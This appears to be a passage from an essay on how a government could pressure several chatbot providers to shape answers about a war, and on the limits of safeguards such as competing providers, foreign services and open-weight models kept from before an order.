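If several companies run chatbots, a government has to reach all of them, and users can compare their answers. This safeguard is weaker when one government has power over the leading providers. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the Trump administration had restricted both companies by the end of June 2026. Those restrictions limited access to models and did not change answers, but a government that can hold back two rivals' products could probably send both of them demand A. A foreign provider is harder to reach, but the government can block its service, and the provider's model may favour another state's account of the war.

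Competing chatbots may also agree because they search the same censored newspapers or run on the same underlying model. When they do disagree, users find out only if they think to ask more than one.

An open-weight model downloaded before the order is the one safeguard here that neither the state nor the developer can alter afterwards. It contains no information about the war, so the user has to supply reports or connect it to a search engine, which may return only permitted sources. Few civilians have the computers or skills to run a large model.

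The old copy could be more useful to testers than to most users. Testers could compare its answers with those of the company's current chatbot to see what had changed, even if the company refused to share its earlier models.
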